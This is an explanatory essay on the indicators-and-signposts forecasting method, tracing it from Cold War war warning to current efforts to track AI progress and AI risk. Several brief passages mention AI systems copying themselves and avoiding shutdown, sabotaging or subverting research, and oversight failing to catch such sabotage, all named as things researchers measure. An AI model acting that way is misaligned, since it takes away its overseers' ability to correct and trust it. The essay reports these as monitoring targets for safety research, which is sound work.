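# Indicators and Signposts of Change: A Structured Foresight Method and Its Use for AI

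## What indicators and signposts are and how a list is made

Indicators and signposts of change is a technique from intelligence analysis for following a situation whose outcome is uncertain. Analysts describe several ways the situation could develop. For each one, they list the events they would expect to see if the world were heading that way, and they check at intervals which of those events have happened. The listed events are called indicators, though people who work in foresight, the study of possible futures, often call them signposts. The technique began as a way of watching for war. Analysts later applied it to political instability, and energy companies applied it to their own scenarios. Researchers now use it to follow the progress of AI and the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

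Analysts write the events down beforehand because people fit new evidence to what they already believe. *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides from Pherson Associates, a US firm that teaches analysts, uses the psychologist Gary Klein's account, in which the brain fits data into a frame and also fits the frame around the data. An analyst who thinks a government is secure can interpret one riot after another as people venting frustration, without ever reaching a point where the belief must change. If the analyst wrote down in January what a riot would mean, explaining it away in June is harder. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) adds that someone who covers the same subject for years may miss the significance of small changes, and recommends indicators or signposts as the remedy.

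### From war warning to a general technique

Early in the Korean War, Canada's Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee wanted to track the likelihood of war by listing specific signs of it. According to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, the Americans already had an advanced system of this kind, and the British had a much less developed one. The Canadians instead ended up with a series of papers titled "Imminence of War".

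*The Monitoring of War Indicators*, Thomas Patton's 1959 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the American system from the inside. A National Indications Center with a staff of 25 and a duty officer around the clock served a Watch Committee of senior officers. Its lists sorted Soviet actions into four stages, from long-range preparations that committed Moscow to nothing to urgent and costly steps that made sense only if an attack was coming. Patton wanted readers of these lists to assume, as a starting point, that the Soviet Union was looking for an opportunity to attack, and so to treat every military exercise as a possible deployment. He thought joint deliberation between agencies would keep this deliberate bias from producing too many false alarms.

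A few years later the center's list had grown to 123 indicators, 33 of them civilian. Ramsey and Boerner, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, noticed that the center had concentrated on one event, a premeditated surprise attack, and that nobody had agreed on what the alternatives were. They proposed seven competing explanations for Soviet behavior, including limited war, guerrilla warfare and a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. This brought the method close to its present form, in which analysts must be able to use a list to distinguish between several possible futures, not just to warn of one.

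The term "structured analytic techniques" came much later. Heuer and Pherson's *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2010) dates its first use in US intelligence to 2005. The term covers written, step-by-step procedures that expose an analyst's reasoning so that others can check it. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) presents such procedures as an answer to the "mind-set" challenge, and a version was circulating by March 2008, when the Defense Intelligence Agency issued its own primer as a companion. Heuer and Pherson put scenarios and indicators together in one chapter. They argue that indicators are especially valuable because they prepare the analyst's mind to recognize early signs of change that it might otherwise overlook. The evidence for this psychological claim is thin. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence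 Community* found that the agencies promoted these techniques strongly but had made little effort to learn whether they improved the analysis.

### Indicator, indication and forecast

Patton defined an indicator as a major action that the Soviets must take before they are ready for hostilities, and an indication as evidence that they are taking it or have taken it. "Active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or surface vessels" was one of the 123 indicators on the center's list. When a Soviet TU-95 flew over the American carrier *Constellation*, Ramsey and Boerner counted this as an indication. Patton complained that everyone tends to blur the distinction between the two words in ordinary use.

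Pherson Associates define indicators loosely as observable phenomena that help to track events and warn of change. They also give a stricter definition, in which an indicator of some phenomenon X is a set of observations "whose joint occurrence would be very unlikely without the occurrence of X". Patton's definition instead concerns steps the Soviets must take before going to war. Such a step is almost certain to be seen if war is coming, so its absence is reassuring. Observations that meet the strict definition are alarming when they do appear, because they are very unlikely unless X is happening. An army has to fuel its trucks before it invades, but it also fuels them for exercises, so fuelled trucks are an indicator in Patton's sense but, on their own, a poor one in the strict sense.

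Indicators can be more informative jointly than singly, as the firm's list for a clandestine drug laboratory shows. Covered windows alone are weak evidence, but covered windows, exhaust fans running in cold weather and acetone bought in multi-gallon lots seldom occur together for innocent reasons.

Observers use that backward-looking list to check whether what they see now fits a pattern known from earlier cases. Doctors use the melanoma checklist (asymmetry, irregular border, color, diameter, evolution) the same way. Observers use a forward-looking list to judge which of several scenarios is emerging. The difference affects how far a list can be trusted, because police can compare theirs with laboratories they have already raided, whereas a list for a future without precedent depends on reasoning about what that future would require.

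An indicator differs from a forecast, which states a probability, such as a 30 percent chance that a government falls within six months. An indicator names something that should change that probability if it happened. *Estimating State Instability* (2012) lists the CIA's indicators among the structured qualitative approaches and says that explicitly predictive frameworks are rare. Analysts who watch indicators but never commit to a forecast can slide into what *Some Thoughts on Political Instability* (1988), an essay by a CIA author whose name the agency withheld, calls the "pressures are building" syndrome. They can claim to have predicted a revolution if one comes, and otherwise say that the pressures are still building. The essay judges that "any statement that cannot be proved wrong by future events is worthless."

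### Building the list

Analysts begin with a question, and a bad question undermines the steps that follow. The Defense Intelligence Agency gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a bad question, because it assumes that Iraq has WMD. Another of its examples, "What is the status of Russia's air defense system?", is too broad for anyone to say what would count as a sign.

Then they write the scenarios, in more detail than seems necessary. Ramsey and Boerner learned that this detail is needed when they asked five experienced judges to rate a sample of indicators against their seven explanations. The judges disagreed on a number of indicators, in some cases because they had read the explanations differently. Much of the disagreement went away once they settled what the terms meant. Ramsey and Boerner then defined every hostile action by seven components: the element of surprise, the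 area attacked, the attacker, the forces, the weapons, the targets and any accompanying diplomatic or economic measures. They tried the formula on Pearl Harbor and the outbreak of the Korean War before applying it to a hypothetical war.

Once the scenarios are set, a group brainstorms what an observer would see if each were under way. Pherson Associates advise considering political, social, technological, environmental, economic and military signs in turn, and borrowing from lists for similar situations. Patton also started with each source of information and asked what it could observe. One planned list, for rail travelers, included only things visible from a train window.

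Brainstorming produces too many items, so the group shortens the list. Two indicators that always move together count the same event twice. Pherson Associates also ask whether the items complement each other and cover the whole subject, since a list without duplicates can still have gaps. Their Indicators Validator is a matrix that rates each indicator against every scenario, so that the group can remove those that fit several scenarios equally well.

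Every item kept on the list needs a person to watch it. Patton proposed a national directory that would assign responsibility for each segment of coverage, however minor. Patton thought trying to make every analyst alert to warning signs was about as promising as a highway safety campaign, and that a small group of officers who looked at information only from the warning point of view would probably work better.

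The reviews follow a calendar so that they take place even when nothing seems to be happening. The Watch Committee kept a weekly schedule: staff screened reports from Friday to Monday noon, member agencies held their own meetings on Tuesday, the committee met for two or three hours on Wednesday and drafted its conclusions during the meeting, and the printed report went out on Friday. This routine helped in emergencies because people who argued over small matters every week could agree quickly on large ones. Occasionally a conclusion reached the White House less than an hour after the committee was summoned.

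Last, the analysts revise the list. Patton admitted that lists often go out of date rapidly, and that the center had not yet produced a satisfactory one for missiles. Pherson Associates give several reasons why a list goes out of date: the original assumptions were wrong, an indicator turned out to be a poor guide, the issue changed, or the people being watched learned what the analysts were looking for. A stale list can encourage analysts to discard evidence that matches nothing on it, which locks them into the kind of fixed frame the list was meant to guard against.

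### Five qualities of a good indicator

Pherson Associates name five qualities: observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique.

An indicator is observable if somebody can collect evidence on it. American embassy staff in Moscow could notice closed subway stations or fire engines missing from their usual places, and Patton thought this might confirm suspicions of civil defense preparations. "Intent to do harm" is not observable until someone specifies what behavior would reveal it.

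An indicator is valid if it tracks what it stands for. Shrinking foreign reserves are a valid sign of a coming payments crisis, because a country in such a crisis is running out of foreign money. Riots are less valid than they seem as a sign that a government will fall. *Some Thoughts on Political Instability* points out that riots lead to further change in some cases and relieve tension in others, and that heavy repression sparks or suppresses unrest depending on the country.

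Two observers with the same evidence will read a reliable indicator the same way. Reserves below a stated number of dollars meet this standard, but "nervous" or "abnormal" behavior does so only if the list defines the word.

An indicator must be stable, meaning that it tracks the same thing at each review. An inflation rate is stable if one office calculates it the same way every month. Parcel deliveries of laboratory glassware are no longer a stable indicator of drug making once the makers learn that the police are watching for them. The makers then collect the glassware in person, so the deliveries stop while the laboratory keeps working.

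A unique indicator points to only one scenario. Ramsey and Boerner considered an expansion of Soviet submarine barrier operations relatively unambiguous because it would increase the Soviet Union's ability to wage general war. New code systems might be preparation for a surprise attack, but they had several other possible explanations.

Few indicators score well on all five qualities, and some of the qualities conflict. An order to attack would be the most distinctive sign of an attack, but it is also the sign an enemy hides best. Similarly, in Patton's four stages, the early preparations give the most notice but do not commit anyone, and the steps that show commitment leave little time to act.

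### A finished product: Zambia, 1984–86

Pherson Associates reproduce a one-page, 24-row matrix of political instability in Zambia. Its rows and layout closely match the country tables in the CIA's *Indications of Political Instability in Key Countries* (1985), a quarterly that applied 85 indicators to 30 countries. Zambia was not one of the 30 in the November 1985 issue.

| Group | Indicators |
|---|---|
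| Social change and conflict | Ethnic or religious discontent; demonstrations, riots and strikes |
| Economic factors | General deterioration; decreased access to foreign funds; capital flight; unpopular changes in economic policies; food and energy shortages; inflation |
| Opposition activities | Organizational capabilities; conspiracy and planning; terrorism and sabotage; insurgent armed attacks; public support |
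| Military attitudes and activities | Threat to the military's interests or dignity; discontent over careers, pay or benefits; discontent over government policies; reports or rumors of coup plotting |
| External factors | External support for the government; external support for the opposition; threat of military conflict |
| Regime actions and capabilities | Repression and brutality; security capabilities; political disunity or loss of confidence; loss of legitimacy |

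The columns are the ten quarters from the start of 1984 to the middle of 1986. In each cell the analyst marks a level of concern on a five-step scale that begins at negligible. The sheet also includes a forecast, kept separate from the indicators, of the prospects for a major change of regime or policy over the next six months and over the period from six months to two years.

Several of the economic rows darken during 1985, including those for food and energy shortages and for unpopular economic policies. The row for insurgent attacks shows no comparable change. A reader who knew nothing about Zambia would quickly see that the strain was economic, that it had lasted for several quarters, and that guerrilla war was not the main worry. The more likely danger was that the government would give way on policy. The CIA's *Zambia* (1986), a memorandum dated July 8, just after the period the last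 column covers, judged that President Kaunda might be preparing to backslide on economic reform.

Each cell in the matrix records how concerned an analyst was but not the event that caused the concern, so a second analyst could not check a rating from the sheet alone.

### Indicators in foresight work

In foresight, the list is usually made at the end of a scenario exercise. Participants have written several possible futures, and they later use the signposts to see which one is happening. In *Monitoring Emerging Issues*, Hines, Baldwin and colleagues (2021) reviewed how well-known practitioners handle this step. Global Business Network, a leading scenario consultancy for two decades, advised clients to derive indicators from the driving forces and uncertainties behind their scenarios. The oil company Shell devoted a 2011 publication, *Signals & Signposts*, to the subject. Hines and colleagues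 found general guidelines in both sources but no concrete process.

They also report that futurists have urged clients for decades to keep monitoring after a project ends, and that clients have mostly ignored the advice because they go back to their "real jobs". This is practitioners' testimony, not a count of projects, but the reason is easy to believe, since a scenario workshop has a budget and an end date and monitoring has neither.

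Their own client, the US Forest Service, relied on a small team of volunteers to scan for emerging issues in forestry, and they designed the monitoring to add as little work as possible. The volunteers would check whether mentions of an issue were becoming more frequent and whether they were moving from fringe sources to credible ones.

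## How to tell whether an indicator is informative

An indicator is informative when it is much more likely to appear under one scenario than under the others. Analysts call this property diagnosticity. If they expect an event under every scenario, it doesn't help them judge which one is unfolding, however alarming it looks. A high fever is worrying, for example, but it does little to help a doctor distinguish influenza from pneumonia, because both cause it.

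In the weeks before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973, Egyptian troop movements were consistent with both an attack and an exercise. An analyst who had listed "Egypt moves troops toward the Suez Canal" as an indicator of war would therefore have learned very little from seeing it happen. More signs of the same kind would not have helped much. When the evidence fits both explanations, analysts tend to keep their original view, so someone who thought war unlikely in August could reasonably still think so in October. To tell the two apart, the analyst needed an indicator that an exercise would not produce, such as hospitals clearing their wards for thousands of wounded.

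In *Structured Intelligence Analysis Techniques*, Çencen, Kocamanoğlu and Berk say that watching indicators might have helped to avoid the intelligence failures before the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Yom Kippur War in 1973. But in the procedure they describe, analysts decide which scenario is most likely by counting how many of its indicators have changed. If the indicators for "attack" are all troop movements, analysts who rely on this count will raise the alarm before every large exercise as well as before a war, and after a few exercises people will stop listening to them.

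### The Indicators Validator

Pherson Associates designed the Indicators Validator to catch uninformative indicators before anyone starts watching for them. A group writes a set of mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a matrix and its indicators down the left side. In each cell, it rates how likely the indicator is to appear if that scenario is true: highly likely, likely, could appear, unlikely or highly unlikely. The most useful ratings are those for scenarios the indicator was not written for, because people who thought of a sign while imagining an attack have often not asked how frequently it appears without one.

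The group then re-sorts the rows to put the most diagnostic indicators at the top, and removes indicators with few "unlikely" or "highly unlikely" ratings. It draws up a revised list for each scenario and checks that every scenario still has enough indicators, since one can lose most of its list at this stage. Brainstorming continues after tracking begins.

The firm's sample matrix compares four possible attacks by the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba: a small-arms assault on the Taj Hotel, small-arms attacks on several targets at once, simultaneous suicide bombings, and simultaneous attacks with hostage-taking. The first two indicators are highly likely under the suicide-bombing scenario and highly unlikely under the other three, so seeing either one would nearly settle which attack to expect. The third is highly likely under every scenario except the hotel assault, where it is unlikely.

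Under the firm's rule, the third indicator is a candidate for removal because it has only one "unlikely" rating, so its appearance cannot single out a scenario. But its absence would make three of the four scenarios much less likely. Because the rule favors indicators that are informative when they occur, a group that applies it mechanically will discard some whose absence would be informative.

### The arithmetic behind the matrix

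The ratings in the 2012 version of the method are words with no score attached. Each of them stands in for a probability, and with actual probabilities the group could calculate how far an indicator should move its opinion. The formula is Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of scenario A divided by the probability of scenario B before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the indicator under A divided by its probability under B. A likelihood ratio of 1 means the indicator is useless for telling A from B.

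Suppose automated research speeds up AI in scenario A, while progress stays gradual in scenario B. An analyst assigns A a probability of 30% and B 70%. The numbers and the three indicators in this example are invented.

| Invented indicator | Probability under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio | A if it appears | A if it does not appear by the due date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies spend more on computing than last year | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 37% | 7% |
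| A company makes a year's usual progress in six months | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 72% | 16% |
| A company replaces its entire research staff with AI | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 100 | 98% | 30% |

Rising spending is weak evidence for A. A almost guarantees it, but it is also likely under B, so seeing it raises the probability of A only from 30% to 37%. The second indicator is stronger evidence, even though it is far from certain if A is true. It is six times as likely under A as under B, so seeing it raises the odds of A from 0.43 (30 to 70) to 2.57, a probability of 72%.

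The last column, which is easy to forget, shows the probability of A if an indicator fails to appear. If the second indicator has not appeared by its due date, the ratio is 0.40 divided by 0.90, and the probability of A falls to 16%. An analyst who would have raised the probability on seeing the indicator has to lower it on not seeing it. This only works if the indicator has a date, since otherwise supporters can always reply that it hasn't happened yet. The spending indicator is quite informative when it fails, like the necessary steps in Patton's definition, because falling budgets would cut the probability of A to 7%.

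An analyst who counts the same evidence twice will get the wrong answer from the formula. Suppose the list contains two near-identical measures of a company's research speed, and both appear. If the analyst multiplies by 6 twice, the probability of A rises to 94%. But once the first measure has appeared, the second is almost sure to follow under either scenario, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the probability should stay at about 72%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only when, within each scenario, knowing whether one indicator has appeared doesn't change the probability of the other. Long lists seldom meet this condition, because many of their items have common causes.

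An indicator with a high likelihood ratio may still not be worth watching. The third one in the table has a ratio of 100, but the analyst will almost certainly never see it. Researchers who study forecasting therefore use a second measure, the value of information, which also takes into account how probable the event is. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) defines it using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when a probability is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. The value of an indicator is the current entropy minus the expected entropy after the analyst learns whether the event happened. By this measure, the first indicator in the table would resolve about 8% of the analyst's uncertainty, the second 22% and the third 1%.

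### Measuring informativeness on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to put such numbers on real indicators of danger from AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of short-term accuracy. In each hour-long interview, the interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the institute defined as the population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. The interviewee then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change this estimate substantially.

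The institute's staff turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough for anyone to settle later. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each question, and the researchers used these quick judgments to choose a shorter set for a careful survey. Respondents estimated the chance of each event and what their estimate of the extinction risk would be if it happened. The eight superforecasters answered nearly all of the survey questions. Eleven experts answered a few each, so every question has four to six expert answers.

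The superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at about 17%. But among the questions due by 2030, both groups ranked first the question of whether AI systems will be shutting a substantial number of people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet, housing or jobs, or restricting their movement. If this happened, the experts' average would rise by a factor of 1.9, to about 32%. However, learning the answer would resolve only 1.3% of the average expert's uncertainty and 3.6% of the average superforecaster's.

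The superforecasters' figure depends on one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it occurred. On average, the other seven would not change theirs. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which warning signs matter most. The evidence for the method is somewhat better. Its questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from public forecasting sites (p = 0.025), but those sites don't select questions for how informative they are, so they are a fairly weak baseline.

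Some of the disagreements are more instructive than the rankings. A question about AI systems buying goods and services on their own had done badly in the first filter, but the researchers randomly chose to include it as a check. The experts ranked it second for 2030, while the superforecasters thought it close to worthless. Another question asked whether the world would still lack an aligned artificial general intelligence (one that is as capable as people across most tasks and reliably does what its makers intend) by 2070. If so, the experts would be more worried and the superforecasters less. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters assumed such a world would have no artificial general intelligence at all. An event's diagnosticity depends on what people think each scenario would look like, so two groups can agree to use an indicator and still disagree more after it happens.

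For the experts, the informative questions also tend to come late. Questions due by 2030 would resolve 0.6% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 5.9% for those due between 2040 and 2070. This difference remained when the researchers removed any one question or respondent. In Patton's four stages of Soviet preparation, the informative indicators also came late.

The institute also asked seven superforecasters about four leading indicators in combination. If all four bad events happened, their estimate of the risk would rise about elevenfold. Multiplying the four separate average effects from the main survey would give a factor of more than a thousand, which would take the probability far above 100%. Outliers inflate those averages, so overlap between the events does not explain the whole gap. The gap is still a good reason to ask people about combinations directly.

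### What divides sceptics from the concerned

An earlier project at the institute brought together eleven people sceptical of AI risk and eleven concerned about it to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change what a person believes. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the concerned were all domain experts. They read, argued and forecast for eight weeks in 2023. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

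One of the best cruxes due to be resolved by 2030 was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow a typical pair's gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The disagreement was mostly about later decades and about how the world works in general, so no list of signs for 2030 was likely to settle it.

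According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute's summary of the project, theoretical arguments typically did not persuade the sceptics, but real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would shift their views. The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and harmful AI, while the concerned group's were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Conditional Trees* found a similar split, with superforecasters preferring concrete harms, but this is not independent confirmation because all eight of its superforecasters had taken part in the earlier project and its surveyed experts came from that project's list of candidates.

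*Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting site Metaculus, opened the extinction question and the four most informative indicators to public forecasting. The study of sceptics appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

### Choosing the event and wording the question

Dai and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, used market prices instead of expert opinion. For each of 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, they had eight language models each propose an event that would be settled within a given 30-day window. A good indicator should move the market's price, so they compared the average price in the 24 hours before the event was settled with the average in the 24 hours after.

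Most of the models did badly. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits of information per question, against 0.007 for a moment picked at random and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. Only three of the eight models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin. The newest models tested date from early 2026 and have since been superseded, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The results still suggest that writing a clear question about the future is much easier than writing an informative one, since for most models, over 90% of proposals were clear enough to settle.

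Small differences in wording could change a question's score substantially. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one model's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The market moved when the police arrested two men, and the first question scored 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, when traders already expected them, and the second question scored 0.002 bits. Dai and colleagues also noticed that many of GPT-5.4's high-scoring questions were about announcements and declared intentions. Prices moved when these came out, but knowing the answers helped other forecasters less than knowing the answers to questions about concrete actions.

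Market prices are an imperfect yardstick because other news can move them in the same two days. The researchers therefore score each model across all its questions and do not treat any single question's score, including the scores of the two about the Louvre, as that question's true value.

### Does the technique improve judgment?

This shows how to find indicators that would change people's minds, but few researchers have tested whether people who use lists of indicators end up closer to the truth. In its 2016 assessment of structured techniques, RAND could list only a handful of relevant experiments. In one from 2000, structured hypothesis testing clearly improved military analysts' accuracy in one trial and had little effect in another. A 2004 experiment tested analysis of competing hypotheses, a matrix method closely related to the Indicators Validator. The method reduced the tendency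 to favor evidence for one's existing view, but only among people with no professional background in intelligence. None of the experiments RAND lists tested indicators on their own.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later worked on both of the institute's studies, reported in 2005 that developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson answer that intelligence agencies use scenarios only to describe futures that policymakers may face, not to predict. That is a fair defense of scenarios but a weaker one of indicators, because analysts use indicators to judge which scenario is becoming more likely.

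RAND's pilot study looked at 63 intelligence documents from 2013 and 2014. Three included a developed set of indicators. One was a CIA assessment that tracked the spread of a form of instability, and the other two put their indicators in an appendix. The reviewers thought that documents using structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes than the rest, which mostly assumed that current trends would continue. This is modest evidence because the sample was small, the reviewers could see which documents used the techniques, and they did not check whether any of the judgments came true.

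RAND's main reservation about indicators is that they rest on historical precedents, which may not signal a break with the past. It credits the CIA assessment with providing a structured way to decide when a historical comparison holds. Papers built around scenarios did worse. Most in one group gave no concrete indicators of which scenario was becoming more likely, and the indicators in others were sometimes too general to detect or measure.

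Critics also object that the ratings are subjective. RAND cites a critique that analysis of competing hypotheses requires a very large number of judgments, many of which rest on unstated assumptions. The Indicators Validator is open to the same objection. Rating 25 indicators against four scenarios takes 100 judgments, and presenting them in a matrix can make guesses look like measurements.

Defenders reply that an analyst who relies on intuition makes the same guesses without writing them down. When the ratings are written down, a reader can change the assumptions and see whether the conclusion still holds. In the *Conditional Trees* survey, for example, readers can see that the superforecasters' top 2030 question ranked first because of a single respondent, and can discount it. The defenders' reply holds when analysts publish their reasoning, but they often don't. Most of the scenario papers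 in one of RAND's samples did not explain where the scenarios came from.

Inspection can expose a careless rating, but only comparing the ratings with what happened can show whether a careful one is right. As a first check, McCaslin and colleagues propose looking in 2030, when many of their questions are due to resolve, at whether the forecasters change their minds by as much as they said they would.

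## Indicators of how fast AI is advancing

Several other lists, about the pace of AI progress, are already old enough to compare with events.

Such lists are useful partly because expert opinion on the subject is so unsteady. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive soon spread after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The belief faded in the second half of 2025 and returned in early 2026, while AI, in the nonprofit's view, became a little more useful every month.

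### Milestones that unlock others

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, look for milestones that many later ones depend on. They call these canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. First they ask experts what current AI methods cannot do, and turn each limitation into a milestone. They ask about limitations because machine-learning researchers know first-hand where their everyday tools fail, but have no special knowledge of the route to human-level AI. Then a group draws a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck on the way to something important.

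Cremer and Whittlestone's trial used interviews with 25 experts from computer science, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields. One canary was flexible memory, the ability to store, recognize and reuse knowledge. On their map, arrows lead from it to learning from changing data, learning continually, and revising old interpretations when new information arrives. The experts supplied only the limitations, while Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows, and they call the map far from definitive.

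A map like this shows whether one event, here AI that matches an average adult on economically relevant tasks, is getting closer. Its arrows have no dates, so it does not separate a fast scenario from a slow one. The map is also hard to check. For example, another canary, the ability to represent the parts of an input separately and recombine them, leads to both flexible memory and mathematical reasoning. AI now helps to solve open problems in mathematics, so if the map is right, AI should have gained this ability some time ago. Nobody can say when, because Cremer and Whittlestone defined the ability in words and gave no test for it.

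### A slow and a fast scenario

In January 2025 Steve Newman, who heads the Golden Gate Institute for AI, wrote two scenarios and derived indicators from the differences between them. Newman defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity.

In the slow scenario, making models larger stops bringing large gains. Reasoning models keep scoring higher on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) such as FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, but they improve only on self-contained tasks with clear answers. AI companies use AI in their own research, but this only doubles its speed. By 2035, AI is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, and the world is otherwise recognizable.

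In the fast scenario, AI generates its own training data and does most of the work of designing and running experiments. New techniques let models learn continuously and handle messy work. Newman still found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs.

Newman's list is unusually easy to test because it comes with dates. On the fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of the indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Newman thought the most important question was how much AI speeds up AI research, but chose other indicators because outsiders might never learn the answer.

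### Five domains and the questions behind them

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) start from the key questions that divide forecasters and ask what evidence would bear on each. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

| Domain | Question it bears on | Status in early 2026 |
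|---|---|---|
| Novel reasoning | Can current methods reach genuine reasoning? | Level with experts on some tests, well below them on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath |
| Research automation | Could AI speed up its own development? | Large reported gains in programming; people still set research strategy |
| Economic value | How far does economic change lag behind ability? | Some workers more productive; no effect visible in aggregate statistics |
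| Compute investment | Do returns diminish at extreme scale? | Largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion |
| Security-sensitive abilities | Can models act on what they know? | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone |

This arrangement lets a reader accept evidence on one question without conceding the others. For example, a reader might conclude that models reason well and still expect the economy to take decades to change. Sarma and colleagues want the table to guide regular assessment and advise against tying automatic responses to it.

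### When AI does the AI research

The most detailed lists of indicators are for the research-automation row. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report that participants with strong views were split between those who expected rapid progress to very advanced systems and those who expected slower progress and an early plateau.

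The camps disagreed about how automation works. Each improvement might make the next one easier, so that progress accelerates dramatically, or the gains might be too small to sustain themselves. The steps AI cannot do might limit the speed of the whole process, as in Amdahl's law from computer science. Or people might keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

The workshop marked six indicators as especially valuable:

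- whether AI completes tasks that take people a long time
- whether it handles "messy" tasks, with vague goals and a lot of context
- whether it picks up new facts and skills as it works
- the size and sophistication of the tasks companies delegate to it
- measurements of research progress, such as the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance
- the impressions of researchers at the companies

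The first indicator and the last two also looked easy to collect. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the most advanced research work, such as proposing ideas and setting strategy. They warn that little evidence about such work may appear until shortly before AI can do everything.

The participants wanted more data, but the report concludes that more data may not settle their disagreement, because either camp can explain away results that don't fit its view. In the report's example, models of the time struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. The slow camp could treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, and the fast camp could blame the software tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The fast camp was right about this, but the slow camp can answer that AI was always going to master tasks with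 checkable results first.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between how much research AI does and the effects of that automation. A company might automate much of its research without progressing any faster, or it might progress faster while its staff lose track of the work. The paper's 14 metrics cover the extent of automation, the rate of progress and the state of human oversight.

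| Source of data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks; scores of people and human–AI teams on such tasks; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage work; tests for misaligned behavior; yearly fall in the computing needed for a given performance |
| Surveys | Staff reports of AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-made work, by level of oversight; incidents in which AI subverts research |
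| Organization | Number and performance of researchers; how computing is divided between activities; computing as a share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

Chan and colleagues intend people to read the metrics together. If AI takes a larger part in important decisions while defects in its work rise, that is more worrying than either change alone. Outsiders can start with estimates of researcher numbers and computing use, but the companies hold most of the other data, so Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry totals.

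### Benchmarks that ran out

The reasoning row of the RAND table was out of date within a year. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning with puzzles that should be unlike anything in a model's training data. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025, according to François Chollet and colleagues, who created the test. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Scores rose similarly on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

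Both benchmarks are now saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the tests can hardly measure further progress. This bears on RAND's question about reasoning and is evidence against the view that current methods would stall on such problems. It helps much less to distinguish between Newman's scenarios, because FrontierMath scores rise in the slow one too. The slow scenario differs in what happens outside mathematics and code, which these tests don't cover.

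Developers also train models to do well on benchmarks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compare some training to teaching a high school student to the SAT. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's reviewers recently graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four more. The test setup can also affect scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% in the standard one.

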